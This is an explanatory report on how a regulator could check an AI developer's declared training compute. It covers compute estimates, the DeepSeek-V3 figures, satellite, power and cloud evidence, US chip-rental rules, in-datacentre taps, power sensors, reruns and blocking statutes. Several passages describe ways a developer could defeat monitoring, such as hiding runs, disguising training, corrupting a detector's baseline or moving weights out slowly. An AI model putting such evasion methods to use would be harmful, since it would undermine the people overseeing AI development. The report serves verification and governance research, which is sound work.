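A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) to predict what comes next. They do about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives an estimate based on the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

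If the invented developer's model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 13.3 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The other common estimate is based on the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could do in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data. If the developer's ten thousand chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 percent utilisation, they would do about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 23 days, as the developer declared. At 50 percent utilisation they would do about 10^25 in the same time. So even if C counted every chip and confirmed every date, it might still not know whether the run had crossed the threshold.

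The design-based estimate has a similar gap. If the developer publishes the model's weights, C can count the parameters but cannot tell from the file how many tokens the developer used. A developer that trained on 17 trillion tokens and declared 13.3 trillion would hide that its run used just over 10^25 FLOP.

### The EU's method and its margin

The European Commission (2025) describes both estimates in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. Providers may use any method if they document their assumptions and the result is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30 percent. The Commission allows this margin because exact figures can be hard to obtain, for example when a provider must make its estimate before training ends.

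A 30 percent error matters in the invented case because a developer that declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might actually have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The total also depends on what counts as training. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission generally counts all computing that contributed to the model's abilities. This includes computing used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by a model), even if the developer later discards most of the text. Suppose the invented developer used another 100-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens and kept only the best tenth. At two operations per parameter for each token, that would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 10^25, but an outsider could not see the discarded text.

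Providers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and research that only taught their staff how to train better. They may also leave out the training of another model whose outputs they used, and calculations the chips repeated to save memory. A complete job log would include those repeated calculations, but the design-based formula does not, so two honest estimates of the same run can differ.

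### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to try both methods. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these figures:

| Item | Declared figure |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, of which each token uses 37 billion |
| Text for pre-training, the main stage | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| Pre-training | 2.664 million chip-hours |
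| Extending how much text the model can read at once | 0.119 million chip-hours |
| Later training | 0.005 million chip-hours |
| Total | 2.788 million chip-hours |
| Assumed rent | $2 per chip-hour |

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, so the design-based estimate should use the 37 billion active parameters. Multiplying 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion training tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. The Commission states the formula for some dense models, in which every token uses every parameter.

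The declared 2.788 million chip-hours are about 10^10 chip-seconds, so each chip would have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, the H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The Commission puts the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. The chips would therefore have run at about 33 percent of that peak, or 35 percent if we count only the pre-training hours.

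DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by the research institute Epoch AI, compares the run with the chips' 8-bit peak and gets a utilisation of about 23 percent. Both percentages describe the same amount of work.

Multiplying the total hours by $2 gives $5.576 million, the cost that made headlines. DeepSeek calculated this from an assumed rental price.

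These figures agree with one another, but DeepSeek supplied all of them, so their agreement does not show that they are true. If DeepSeek had reported half the real number of tokens and half the real chip-hours, the implied utilisation would be the same and the declared compute would be half the real amount. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting. They would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules, but honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. In the invented case, C needs to distinguish 8 × 10^24 from 10^25, a difference of only 25 percent.

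The declared hours also exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of one of its R1 reasoning models, and the declared figures do not appear to include the computing used to train that model or produce those outputs. Under the EU's method, DeepSeek could leave out R1's training but would have to count the computing used to produce the outputs, unless the outputs were publicly accessible.

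### The dispute over DeepSeek's figures

Many people doubted that such a good model could have cost so little. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, an affiliated investment firm, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s. heise online's *DeepSeek* reported that the $5.6 million was probably only a small part of the total cost.

That may be right without contradicting the technical report, which gives the cost of one training run, not of the whole company. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million chip-hours in a year, of which the declared run would use 0.6 percent. With that many chips, DeepSeek could have trained a much bigger model. At the speed implied for V3, 10,000 H800s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 35 days.

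Epoch AI considered it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported the cost. It thought the declared hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. Some doubters had pointed out that V3 did better on tests than Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much computing to train. Epoch AI attributed V3's stronger results mainly to its better design.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also check a declaration by estimating a model's training compute from its test scores, since larger training runs tend to produce better models. The comparison with Llama shows a weakness in this method. If C had calibrated the method on Llama 3 70B, it would have concluded that V3 took more than twice the declared amount of compute. A surprisingly good score is a reason to ask questions, but it can also mean that the developer has found a more efficient way to train.

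Estimates become less certain as developers disclose less. DeepSeek built R1 by training its V3 model further, but its paper on R1 left out how many questions the model practised on at each step and how many answers it tried. Epoch AI took both numbers from an earlier DeepSeek paper and estimated that the main stage of this extra training used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It warned that this estimate could easily be twice the true figure.

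### What outsiders can see

C can look for evidence that does not come from the developer. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe five methods that a government can use without the other country's permission, and how someone might defeat each one:

| Evidence | What it could tell C | How to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
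| Electricity use | The most chips a site could be running | Mask the consumption, or put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | How many advanced chips entered a country | Use older or locally made chips |
| Financial records | Who paid for large purchases of chips | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | What a particular run did and how long it took | Keep the team small and secretive |

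A building's electricity supply can sometimes show that a declaration is wrong. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, uses 1.5 kilowatts, so the invented developer's 10,000 chips would need 15 megawatts. If the building in B had a supply of only 5 megawatts, it could run about 3,300 chips, which would do at most 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 23 days at the declared utilisation. C would then know that the developer had given the wrong place, dates or hardware.

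Knowing the power capacity of a large site rules out much less. A 100-megawatt data centre could run about 67,000 of these chips and reach 10^25 FLOP in just over four days. Monthly electricity records would not help much if the site had many customers. Six more days on 10,000 chips would use about 2.2 gigawatt-hours, or 3 percent of what the site consumes in a month at full power. Ordinary changes in other customers' use could easily hide that. Wasil and colleagues likewise think coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

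Companies sometimes announce how many chips they have. Erben and colleagues mention that Meta announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s. At the speed in the invented case, those chips could do 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the announcement about whether a particular Meta model crossed the threshold.

Epoch AI's estimates of the power capacity of the largest AI data centres have the same limit. They help identify companies that could do a very large training run, but the same chips are also used to run experiments and serve customers. To estimate one model's training compute from a site's capacity, an outsider needs to know how the company divided its chips between these uses. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that, among developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about this. There still seems to be no reliable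 public estimate for closed frontier models released in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Someone who worked on the run could tell C whether it lasted 23 days or 29. Wasil and colleagues cite an SEC programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers together received $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. Under a similar programme, an engineer whose information led C to fine the developer €300 million could receive €30 million to €90 million. However, C could not stop B from prosecuting the engineer for revealing secrets. C would also need documents to support the engineer's account, since a reward that large might attract false reports.

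A spy might obtain the job log itself. But a regulator may find it hard to use the log openly without exposing the source, and the developer would be entitled to ask where it came from.

### Rented chips and their users

Satellite images and customs records can help locate chips but not identify who is using them. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among importers of the most advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy these chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Anyone relying on import figures would have attributed the computing power to Malaysia, even when a Chinese company was using it to train a model.

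The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk, that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. He thought much of it was for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and other Chinese firms, and some belonged to American companies such as Microsoft. A satellite image would not show which customer was using which building.

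Cloud providers know more, because they have to bill their customers and keep the machines running. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask them how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how fast the connections between the chips were. Tens of thousands of closely connected chips running for weeks would be good evidence of a large training run.

This would give C an upper limit on the size of the run. Suppose the operator's invoice showed that the developer had rented 10,000 chips for 30 days, enough for slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer could still say that it had trained the model for 23 days and spent the last week on safety tests, which do not count under the EU's method. C would need the job log to check this.

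The developer could also divide its work between several cloud providers so that no single invoice looked suspicious. If the developer and the provider belonged to the same company, the invoice would hardly be independent evidence. C might also have no power to demand the invoice. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary system in which developers ask their providers for the records and submit them as proof. Honest developers could do this today, but the system would not reveal a provider that a developer chose not to mention.

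To find undisclosed rentals, governments could require cloud providers to identify their large customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. A 2023 American executive order included a basic version of this, requiring American cloud providers to report foreigners who used their services to train highly capable models. The order also required companies to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. The developer's 10,000 chips would have had a tenth of that speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

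### The American rule of November 2026

A US rule on renting chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the rule as a way to prevent companies from China and other restricted countries from using American technology to train advanced models.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give such a company access to a "significant volume of computing power". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined peak speed, at one site or several linked ones. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard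 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed in the invented case, 750 chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. A data centre that was serving restricted companies above the limit when the rule took effect has 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

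Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are restricted companies, including through indirect ownership, and keep records of the checks. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also required when someone else uses the chips to train or supply a model for a restricted company. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by having a company in Singapore rent the chips and do the training.

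Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil generally need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the recipient meets reporting requirements. Malaysia's trade minister has separately said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports.

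These records could help C attribute a training run. If A is China and B is Malaysia, the supplier's file may show that the developer had access to 10,000 chips, even if the developer rented them through another company. But C would have to get the file from the supplier, the data centre or the US government. The file would give the speed of the chips available to the customer, but C would still need to know how long and how heavily the customer used them. If A is France or Canada, the rule does not require anyone to ask about the customer's computing.

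The rule could also make past runs harder to investigate. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The bureau now says that providing it to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to the National Law Review's toaster article. An operator that rented chips to a Chinese developer in 2025 may therefore be reluctant to confirm the rental to C, because the confirmation could be used against the operator in the United States. WilmerHale also says the rule appears to expand the bureau's authority, so companies may challenge it in court.

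### What would settle the question

C could resolve the dispute over 23 or 29 days with a complete job log, the operator's usage records and an account of any other chips the developer used. All of these would have to come from people with access to the data centres. Outside evidence might still be good enough for less exact questions, and governments could test this on runs of known size.

Suppose developers in several countries agree to include twenty training runs they had already planned in a test, and deposit the job logs with a third party. Analysts then estimate the size of each run using only what C might have, such as the published model, satellite images, electricity figures and customs records. If nearly all the estimates were within 10 percent, C could distinguish 8 × 10^24 from 10^25 FLOP without B's help. If they were often wrong by a factor of two, C should use such estimates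 only to look for much larger lies.

The developers should also hide a few more runs on rented chips in other countries, without telling the analysts how many. If an analyst estimated every declared run correctly but found none of the hidden ones, that would show that C can check the runs a developer declares, but not whether the developer has declared them all.

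## What monitoring inside the data centre could add

Devices inside the data centre in B could record what the chips do as they run. C would then have evidence from equipment that its own engineers had examined, and would depend less on the operator's log. B would have to agree to the installation, which is hard to arrange between rivals. Most of the equipment also exists only as designs or laboratory prototypes.

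### Declared and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, requires a verifier to confirm that declared work was as described and to show that no undeclared work took place. For the first task, C needs evidence that the declared computation produced the model now on sale. For the second, devices attached to known chips can help reveal an unreported job, but C would have to find an unreported data centre by other means.

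C has to do both tasks well because a dishonest developer will pick whichever is easier to get around. If C had a 95 percent chance of catching a false record but only a 10 percent chance of noticing an unreported job, the developer would keep accurate records of the 23 days and do the other six days' work as an unreported job.

### Six layers of evidence

The working paper describes six largely independent methods, which it calls layers, for doing both tasks. In principle, each could work without the others, so C would still have some evidence if one failed.

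| Layer | What C could learn | What C has to trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Which program, model and data each chip used | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering | Some versions are on sale, but probably not secure enough against a hostile government |
| Network taps | What data passed between chips or servers, or in and out of the building | The taps, after both sides have examined them | The most thorough version needs redesigned hardware |
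| Physical sensors, combined with reruns of declared work | Whether power use and results fit the declared work | The sensors, and separate computers for the reruns | Needs research, but can be added to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees decide to report | That someone who knows will speak | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Whether employees' accounts agree | The interviewers' ability to notice a lie | Could start soon |
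| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | C's own agencies, or an ally's | Agencies exist, but nobody knows how well this would work |

The chips' own security features would provide the most complete information. A chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement of what it is or what it ran, using a secret key that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. But the chip that does the work also produces the attestation, and the suspect controls the building it is in. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' protections. Hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

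Engineers can design separate taps and sensors for security alone and attach them to chips that are already in use. These devices are less precise because they observe a chip only from outside. The researchers think the devices suit rules that can tolerate a small share of unexplained computing. They may be precise enough for the invented case, where the disputed six days make up about a fifth of the chips' time.

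The layers that rely on people need no new technology. A frontier model usually takes hundreds of staff, and Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors. But far fewer people might know that a run had lasted six days longer than declared, and AI is taking over more of the engineering work. The researchers suggest that employees regularly meet inspectors in person. If everyone attends, going to a meeting does not identify anyone as an informer.

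### One check from start to finish

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya follows one customer's request through a proposed monitoring system. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for international limits on AI and so has a reason to want such a system to work. But Cankaya lists many unsolved problems in the paper, which is a working draft, and asks experts to point out mistakes.

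Suppose a customer sends a question to a model that is running in B. A network tap, a device that copies all passing traffic, is fitted to the cable into the building. It computes a hash of each small group of data in either direction and sends only the hashes to C. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which job each part belongs to. C cannot work out the question or the answer from the hashes, but the operator cannot change the stored traffic unnoticed, because it would no longer match them.

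Later, C picks a few hashes at random. The operator must then feed the matching data, the model and its technical settings into a separate group of computers in the same building that have no internet connection. These computers recompute the hashes to confirm that the data are unchanged, run the declared model on the question again, and compare the new answer with the recorded one. The machine that runs the model never receives the recorded answer, so it cannot pass the check by copying that answer.

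Neither C nor the operator would trust the other's computers to do this. Cankaya therefore proposes at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by C, one by the operator and one by a third party. Every set receives the same data, and no result leaves the building unless the results from all the sets match. If the sample passes, C learns only that it passed.

If the operator cannot produce the data, it has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret. The operator may have lied about the model, but it may also have recorded a setting wrongly or had a faulty chip. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, or a dishonest operator could blame every one on a fault.

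The developer worries that C's tap might secretly send out the model's weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes an optical splitter, a simple glass component that sends the same light down two fibres. One fibre leads to C and the other to the operator, which can recompute every hash and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides can inspect the splitter far more easily than a processor. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

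Nobody has built the tap yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The building also has to be guarded to ensure that all data pass through the tap. C therefore doesn't need to trust the operator's chips, but it still needs cameras or people it trusts on site.

### How many records C has to check

If a share f of the records is false and C checks k of them at random, the chance that it picks at least one false record is

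1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1 percent and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The result does not depend on the number of records, so 300 checks would be enough for a data centre of any size. To catch a false share of 0.1 percent with 96 percent probability, C would need 3,200 checks.

Suppose the chips in B trained the model for 29 days, but the operator recorded the last six days as ordinary customer service. About 20 percent of the 7 million chip-hours would then have false records, and 14 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding a false record would be harder if the developer had used a small part of a much larger site. In a year's records from a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same 1.4 million chip-hours would be only 0.16 percent of the total, and C would need about 1,900 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

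These figures assume that the operator cannot predict which records C will pick, and that a check on a false record always exposes it.

### Why a rerun may not match

An honest record can fail a check because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 0.4 to 100, gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips divide each large sum among many small units, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip is handling together.

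C could accept answers that are nearly the same, but then a dishonest operator could hide something in the permitted differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether this tolerance is necessary. With the same type of chip, the same software and the same number of requests, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, except when a few routines added up partial results in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip. It worked on a complete pass through a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

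Critics object that exact reruns would burden honest and dishonest customers alike, giving both a reason to move to data centres without monitoring. The operator would have to freeze its software, mathematical libraries and custom code, and check everything again after each update. An earlier method of forcing identical results also reduced how much work a system could do by about 20 percent.

Cankaya answers that the operator can leave its software as it is and record which version it used. Most of the other conditions stay the same while a model is running. The number of requests handled together changes, but recording it adds only one number for each pass through the model.

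This is a good answer for inference, which means running a finished model. C's question is about training, which the experiments did not cover. To rerun part of a training run, C's computers would need a copy of the weights from the start of that part and another from the end. In the invented case, each copy would take about 200 gigabytes. If the operator saved one every hour for 23 days, it would have to store about 110 terabytes, and each check would take 10,000 chip-hours. If it saved one every minute, a check would take only about 170 chip-hours, but the copies would fill 6,600 terabytes. (The real files would be larger, because training also has to save other data.)

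Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an outsider check a calculation without seeing the data, might one day replace the separate computers. According to Cankaya, one system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of 2,048 text tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 300 proofs would take about 67 hours on one chip, or 40 minutes on a hundred. But existing proofs do not reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, so Cankaya treats them as a backup plan for now.

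### Signs of work that nobody declared

C cannot randomly sample records that the operator never made. But a chip draws current whether or not anyone records the job, and the pattern of that current depends on the work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity.

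Earlier studies used labelled examples to build programs that recognise AI training. Those programs were right about 97 or 98 percent of the time, but they missed training much more often when it was disguised in certain ways that the examples didn't include. In one study, detection fell to 43 percent. Kimpson instead built a program using only examples of permitted work and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, usually within a few seconds.

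A sensor like this could address C's dispute directly. If the operator says the chips spent the last six days processing customers' queries, the current they drew should resemble that of chips known to be doing that work.

The experiment used one chip and a model about 600 times smaller than the invented developer's. Kimpson also did not test an operator that kept changing its disguise to beat the detector. The detector has to learn from a recording of permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector may later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. C's inspectors would therefore have to control the recording, and they should regularly run known training to check that the detector still catches it.

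False alarms would also be a problem in a large data centre. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if 10,000 chips behaved the same way, there would be about 27,000 false alarms a day. Nobody could investigate them all, and a cheat could hope that C would learn to ignore them. C could respond only when many chips raised an alarm together. A large training run would probably set off thousands at once, whereas most faults would affect only a few chips.

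Taps make it hard to get a finished model out of the building, though they do not stop a hidden training run. Engineers probably cannot block every unofficial signal, such as a faint radio transmission, but Cankaya thinks they could realistically keep their combined rate below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out 200 gigabytes of weights would take about 50 years. A few pages of text could still leave in minutes, so this limit protects much better against someone removing a stolen or undeclared model than against someone secretly asking a model questions.

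Some data centres may not be allowed to train large models. For these, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other but have only a slow link to the rest of the building. The link could easily carry text answers but would be too slow for large-scale training, because the groups would constantly have to exchange adjustments to the model's weights. This could probably be done with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any of the developer's code.

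### Where is the chip?

C can estimate a chip's location from how quickly the chip replies to a message. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends the chip an unpredictable number and receives a signed reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay.

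An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but it cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. Several servers in different places give a better estimate than one. Even so, a circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so C could not tell from a 10-millisecond reply which of three countries the chip was in.

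The reply shows only that something holding the chip's secret key was nearby. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (March 2026), a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report, warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. With the key, a different device could answer in the chip's place. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since the owner may have smuggled the chip abroad or just switched it off.

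American lawmakers are interested in location checks mainly as a way to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export. In December 2025, Nvidia was developing optional software for its customers that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies. This could help honest operators prove where their chips are, but smugglers would not install it.

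A location check, like customs records, would not show who was using a chip. In the invented case, C could confirm that 10,000 chips were in B throughout the month, but it would still not know how many days they were used to train the model.

Inspectors could do much of this without new technology. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin straight away by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that no chips leave. These inspections would need more access than a remote check, but C would not have to rely on a key inside the chip.

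### Testing a model without seeing its weights

Some of the same technology could help C with safety evaluations. C may want to test a model whose developer refuses to hand over the weights. C may also want to keep its test questions secret, so that the developer cannot train the model to pass.

Confidential computing is a set of chip features meant to let two parties combine their secrets for one agreed purpose. Both sides first read and agree to the program that will run the test. The developer then supplies the weights and C supplies the questions, both encrypted so that only that program, on that particular hardware, can decrypt them. The chip runs the test and signs the result to show that it came from the agreed program.

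The developer might fear that C could learn its secrets by asking questions. The program can limit this risk by releasing only the word "pass" or "fail" and by preventing C from reading individual weights.

Confidential computing could also help show that the tested model is the one on sale. If the server that answers customers has the same security features, it can produce an attestation of the weights it has loaded. C can compare this with the attestation from the test instead of relying on a hash supplied by the developer.

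*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The pilot is good evidence that the method can work when the parties cooperate, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a government trying to break it. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 alone in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology and its supporting security features.

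The two sides could instead use ordinary computers in a room that both guard. C would supply the machines and make sure they ran the test properly. The developer would control the doors and cables, so that only the result could leave. This would be slower and more expensive, but neither side would have to rely on a chip's secret key.

None of this would improve the test itself. MIRI notes that in 2026 the abilities of AI models were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

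### American chips in the Gulf

The closest existing practice relies more on conditions attached to chip sales than on new monitoring devices. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to each buy American chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The approvals were conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which the department's announcement did not specify.

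A programme the department set up in 2024 to approve foreign data centres in advance is a fuller example of such conditions. Applicants had to describe their customers and their physical and computer security, report on the chips they received, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials.

These arrangements show that a government can get access to a data centre abroad if it controls something the operator needs. The sites are also large enough to matter, since 35,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over eight days even if they were as slow as those in the invented case.

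However, like the American rule on rented chips, these arrangements serve mainly to keep computing power away from China and other restricted countries. A report could satisfy the American government on that point without including how much computing a particular model took or which safety tests it passed, and C would have to ask the Americans for the report. C could not set similar conditions itself, because it does not make the chips.

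### A trial at a working data centre

C should not rely on any of these devices until people with a strong motive to beat them have tried and failed. An operator could install taps and sensors on 1,000 chips that serve real customers, add a separate group of computers for the reruns, and run this setup for three months. During that time, an independent team would hide 60 jobs among the ordinary ones, with the operator's full help. Some would be training runs that the operator recorded as serving customers, and others would have no record. Each job would take between 0.1 and 20 percent of the chips' time. The people monitoring the devices would not know how many hidden jobs there were or when they ran.

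If the monitors found all 60 jobs, C could be about 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than 5 percent of similar jobs. If the monitors missed only the small jobs, C could still use them to settle a dispute over a fifth of the chips' time, but not to look for a small job in a huge data centre. The hidden team should be free to change its methods after each failure, as a real cheat would.

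The trial should also count false alarms and measure how much the monitoring slows the chips down. Cankaya expects operators to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 percent. A second independent team should try to steal the developer's secrets through the devices, because no developers will accept a monitor that leaks their model weights.

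The people reading the devices should work for a different government from the one that hosts the data centre. Otherwise the trial could succeed technically and still not show whether foreign inspectors could get visas, bring in their equipment and send their results home.

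## What happens when a developer or its government refuses access

Foreign inspectors would need B's permission at every stage of such a trial, and B may refuse. The developer may also refuse, to protect its secrets or because its declaration is false. Even if the developer is willing to answer, the law may forbid it. C can respond by keeping the model out of its market. This might eventually get C the job log, or it might leave C with neither the model nor the log.

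### Laws that forbid an answer

Blocking statutes forbid people to give evidence to foreign authorities, and China has one of the broadest. Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) bars anyone in China from providing "data stored within the territory" to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The ban applies to all such data, so it would cover a job log that contained nothing personal or secret. The article doesn't limit the ban to data the foreign authority asked for, so a developer that volunteered its log could also break the law. An AI regulator that can fine companies would probably count as a law enforcement body, because the Chinese term includes administrative enforcement.

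Chinese authorities can fine a company that breaks the rule up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious. These fines are small compared with the EU's, but in serious cases the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, and they can fine the managers responsible. The law also lets the authorities approve access. They handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of "equality and reciprocity", so C might get the log by asking Beijing, especially if C would answer a similar Chinese request.

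Article 41 of China's Personal Information Protection Law sets the same condition for personal information, according to the English text in CYRILLA, an online collection of digital-rights laws. A log that names engineers would therefore need approval under both laws, and deleting the names would remove only the need for approval under the Personal Information Protection Law. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for lawyers, also mentions the Commerce Ministry's rules against foreign laws that apply unjustifiably outside their own territory. Under these rules, the ministry can order Chinese companies not to comply with such a law.

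State-secrecy law is more frightening for the people involved. Anyone who gives Chinese state secrets to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison, and the most serious cases can bring a life sentence or the death penalty. Chinese accounting firms cited these laws when the SEC, the American securities regulator, demanded their work papers for fraud investigations. In January 2014 an SEC judge suspended the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for six months. The firms appealed, and a year later they settled for $500,000 each. By then the SEC had begun to receive work papers through China's securities regulator, so the secrecy laws had delayed the evidence but not blocked all of it.

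France's 1968 blocking statute, which parliament widened in 1980, forbids French companies and residents to give foreign public authorities economic, industrial or technical information if this would harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It also forbids anyone to seek or provide such information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, except under a treaty or other law. An individual can face six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. Prosecutions are very rare. In the best-known case, France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine in 2007 against a lawyer who had tried to get information from a former director of a French insurer. He was helping the American lawyers of California's insurance commissioner, so the statute did obstruct a foreign regulator. Since 2022, a French company that receives a foreign request must report it to a government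 office, which advises within a month whether the statute applies.

American export controls could have a similar effect, although their purpose is different. They restrict the transfer of listed technology to foreigners, even inside the United States. The regulations count "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" as a release if it reveals controlled technology or source code. An evaluator from C who only sent questions to a model would probably not need a licence, but one who read the design documents of an advanced chip might. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would also have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It announced in May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but it could add weights to its list again. There seems to be no public case of a developer using export controls to turn away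 a foreign safety regulator.

### How courts respond

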